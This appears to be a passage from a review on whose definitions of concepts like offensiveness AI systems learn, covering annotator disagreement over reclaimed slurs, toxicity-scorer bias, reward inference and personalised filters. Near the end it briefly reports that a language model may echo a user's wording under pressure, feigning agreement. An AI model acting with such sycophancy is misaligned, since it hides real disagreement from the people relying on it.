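People in the same group can disagree even on narrower questions. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as signs of friendship or pride. They recruited 21 annotators, each from the group targeted by the slur they judged. For each slur, six to nine annotators judged 100 posts. They said whether each use was reclaimed, whether it was derogatory, and whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech if the author belonged to the group and if the author was an outsider.

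The table shows their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

| Question | Slur against LGBTQIA+ people | Slur against women | Slur against Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclaimed use, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is it derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
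| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

The study asked about the use of a slur separately from the decision to report it, and people disagreed about both, so the disagreement was not only about how severe a penalty should be. But some of it came from missing context. Two people read a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" differently because only one of them took it as a reference to Beyoncé. They could still have defined a reclaimed slur in the same way.

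Chance and colleagues recruited a small number of annotators through organisations for people working in AI, and do not claim that these annotators represent their communities. The results still show that members of the same group can disagree, which makes "the group's definition" hard to identify.

### Whose definition the scorer learns

Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector, gives a post the same score whoever wrote it. Chance and colleagues compared these scores with the share of annotators who would report each post. For the slur against Black people, the scores were much closer to that share when annotators assumed an outsider had written the post (an average gap of 0.14) than when they assumed a Black author (0.42).

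Sap and colleagues also compared the detector's scores for anti-Black posts with people's ratings of racism. The correlation was 0.29 for people who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for the rest, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Both comparisons suggest that a shared scorer can fit some people's definitions better than others', though neither links the pattern to particular labellers.

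Selecting raters can narrow a concept's definition even when the raters come from many groups. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, measure whether a rater's higher scores go with more serious safety violations, and whether those scores separate violations from acceptable cases. They judge seriousness by the ratings of either trained raters who follow guidelines or the other members of the crowd. They suggest using the measure to select raters, but a careful rater with an unusual definition could do as badly on it as a careless one, so selection might remove the people whose disagreement is informative.

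Replacing human labellers with a language model may not help. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024) finds that alignment training reduces the diversity of concepts in language models. Barreto and colleagues instead learn features from the choices of many identified raters. This lets more people influence how a concept is defined, although training still favours the distinctions that matter to most raters.

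### A strong objection that looks like indifference

Suppose a labeller's idea of offensiveness is mostly about swearing, while a user's is mostly about prejudice. They agree about a neutral comment.

| Comment | Shared score | User's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly, with swearing | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Polite, but prejudiced | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |

The user cares strongly about offensiveness, with a weight of −4 on their own scores. The software has only the shared scores and fits the weight that best explains the user's choices. If all three pairs appear equally often in the data, that weight is about −0.3.

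| Choice | User's actual probability | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral over swearing | 69% | 56% |
| Neutral over prejudiced | 97% | 52% |
| Swearing over prejudiced | 94% | 46% |

The software gives offensiveness a weight near zero, as if the user hardly cared about offensive comments and chose almost at random. If the company uses this weight to filter the user's feed, prejudiced comments will get through. A larger negative weight would remove more of them, but it would remove friendly swearing first. With separate scores for swearing and prejudice, two weights would describe this user perfectly.

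### Inferring what a person understands

Rane and colleagues give a mathematical account of this kind of mistake. An observer sees a person's route ζ and wants to know their reward R. The person plans with their own understanding of where each move leads, T̃, which may differ from the truth, T. Standard methods assume that the two are the same. Rane and colleagues infer the reward and the understanding together:

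P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Suppose Alice, the coffee buyer from their example, goes to the fast-food place twice and the bakery once. On the two fast-food trips, the only way to the bakery was through the unlocked building. Assume that 95% of the time she picks her favourite of the places she believes she can reach, and that there is an even chance she knows the building is unlocked. An observer who is sure that she knows this will be 95% confident that she prefers fast food. An observer who allows for both possibilities will be 91% confident that she prefers the bakery, because that preference explains all three trips if she thought the building was locked.

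Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse the standard method's behaviour can be:

loss ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ is how much the next step's reward counts relative to this step's, and R_max is the size of the largest reward. The last term is the biggest difference between what a move does and what the person thinks it does. It is 2 for someone who is certain that an open door is locked. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the limit is 180, although no two plans can differ by more than 20. The formula is informative only for much smaller misunderstandings, so the simulations are better evidence that the problem is serious.

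In the maze experiment, 100 people judged which goal each of four walkers preferred. For three of the walkers, 98% or 99% of people were right. For the fourth, who overlooked the shortcuts to the preferred goal, 70% were right. People's judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the standard method's, but each correlation is based on only four points. The instructions warned that some walkers might not notice the shortcuts, so the experiment shows that people can allow for a different understanding when someone points it out, but not that they would think of it themselves.

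The joint method had the same help, because the researchers had programmed in both understandings. It could not have inferred one they had left out. The comparison with groups is also imperfect, since Alice is wrong about the door, while a user who defines offensiveness by prejudice isn't making a mistake. But in both cases, an observer who considers only one definition will misjudge what the person wants.

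### Reasons to keep one definition

People often share concepts closely enough for practical purposes. *Concept Alignment* points out that one person may think of a red, sweet apple and another of a green, tart one, but they can still talk about apples. Marti and colleagues estimated the probability that a word stood for more than one concept at 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, which suggests that people's concepts differ more on contested subjects. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that people can coordinate without agreeing on concepts at all. A concept of "upright" taught to a robot will probably suit most households, even if their members disagree about what is offensive.

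Region explains a small share of the variation in the offensiveness data, which supports a version of this reply. This is evidence against each region having its own concept, but individuals differ much more than regions do, so a single definition would still fit many people badly.

Another reply is that developers can always add concepts. A robot can learn a new concept from a few guided movements, and a moderation system can score swearing and prejudice separately. This addresses the claim that weights can't restore a missing distinction, but only after someone notices that the distinction is missing and teaches it.

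The best reason for a common definition is that some concepts are used to protect people from one another. If everyone could apply their own definition of racism to their posts, the study by Sap and colleagues suggests that people with racist beliefs would excuse many anti-Black posts. A published rule also lets users appeal decisions and lets outsiders check whether a company applies the rule consistently. Davani and colleagues themselves warn that a group's tendency to find more or less content offensive does not necessarily justify a different moderation policy for that group.

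*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying, distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. A prescriptive protocol gives annotators a rubric to apply, while a descriptive one asks for their own judgement. Personal judgements are a good basis for deciding what a user sees in their own feed. To decide what nobody may post, a company needs a rubric, and it should choose that rubric openly instead of inheriting it from whoever labelled the data. Even a carefully written rubric can harm the people it is meant to protect, for instance if it leads the company to remove Black users' posts for words they have reclaimed.

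### Noticing that a distinction is missing

A system can't ask for a new concept until it detects that the existing ones are inadequate. In the swearing example, the model with the best-fitting weight predicts a 46% chance that the user will prefer the comment with swearing to the prejudiced one. The chance of five such choices in a row would be 2% if the model were right, but about 75% given the user's real preferences. A run like this suggests a missing distinction rather than carelessness, because a careless user's choices would be inconsistent. It isn't proof, since about 2% of users whom the model describes correctly would produce the same run by chance.

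*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) introduces a related test for demonstrations. If someone keeps a feature nearly constant, such as a cup's distance from a laptop, the demonstrations specify it well. If the cup's height varies widely, the robot reports that it is unsure about height and asks for demonstrations that address it. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, the robot recovered the reward better with these targeted requests than with random ones. But it can measure variation only in features it already has, so the test can identify uncertain preferences but can't detect missing concepts.

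Once the robot detects that something is missing, it still has to identify what. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) extends the guided movements of FERL by letting people move objects while the robot's motion stays fixed, so that only the moved object can explain the person's reaction.

### Letting users reteach a concept

A user who disagrees with a shared definition can replace it with their own. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, note that sliders for adjusting a filter's sensitivity fail when users define the concept differently. They asked 37 non-programmers to build personal filters for YouTube comments in three ways: labelling examples, writing keyword rules and writing instructions for a language model. Each person had 15 minutes per method, and the researchers tested each filter on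 100 comments its creator had labelled.

Written instructions gave the best F1 scores, 0.14 higher than labelling and 0.11 higher than rules. They caught more unwanted comments, but overall accuracy was the same for all three methods. Compared with labelling, instructions must therefore have wrongly removed about one extra acceptable comment for every extra unwanted one they caught.

The filters also stopped improving early. Those based on instructions reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes on average. People found it easy to name another kind of unwanted comment but hard to explain finer distinctions, such as between a mild insult and a serious attack. One participant observed that the model might label words as extreme that the participant would not. Newer language models may follow instructions about these distinctions better, but users would still have to recognise and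 describe them.

Conversation might make it easier to find where meanings differ. *Alignment Games* (2026) proposes structured exchanges in which a person and an AI system do this using examples and contrasts. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model may simply repeat the user's wording under pressure, which looks like agreement but hides the difference. Asking both sides to classify a few new cases would be a better check than comparing their wording.

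### Modelling each annotator

Software can also learn a separate pattern of judgement for each person, without anyone writing down a definition. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a competition to predict individual annotators' labels. The tasks were to detect sarcasm and irony, and to judge whether two questions mean the same thing and whether one statement follows from another. The table compares the best system's average error with the error from always giving the most common label.

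| Task | Annotators | Average labels from each | Error with the most common label | Error of the best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 37 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony | 506 | 186 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Same meaning | 4 | 500 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Follows from | 4 | 483 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The large gains in the last two tasks are a poor guide to what a system could learn about ordinary users. Only four annotators took part, each labelling hundreds of items, and the leading systems also read the annotators' written explanations. For irony, only the winning team did significantly better than always giving the most common label.

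Part of every gain over always predicting the most common label may come from understanding the text better, since that baseline ignores the text. The winning team's tests are better evidence that information about individual annotators helps. Adding an annotator's previous labels greatly improved predictions, while adding demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, found nationality and ethnicity useful.

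Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore doesn't show how many labels a new user would have to provide. Giving each user a separate model also makes it harder to hold a company to a common standard, because two people may get different verdicts on the same comment and neither can cite a rule.

### A separate version for each group

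Group versions of a concept need less data from each person, but they work only if people within each group define the concept the same way. In D3CODE, agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, while each region's agreement with the others ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. A regional version would therefore fit most people little better than a global one. Grouping participants by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values gave one group with agreement of 0.18, but agreement in other groups was as low as 0.07.

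A system can predict the spread of opinion instead of choosing groups. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* does this for cyberbullying. For example, a model might predict that 60% of annotators would call a message moderate and 40% severe. This keeps the disagreement visible but doesn't identify which view a particular user holds.

Some group definitions also depend on who is speaking. In the study of reclaimed slurs, annotators often changed their minds about reporting a post when they imagined a different author. To apply their judgements, a platform would have to know or guess each author's race, gender or sexuality. Davani and colleagues considered sexual orientation too sensitive to ask about in their survey.
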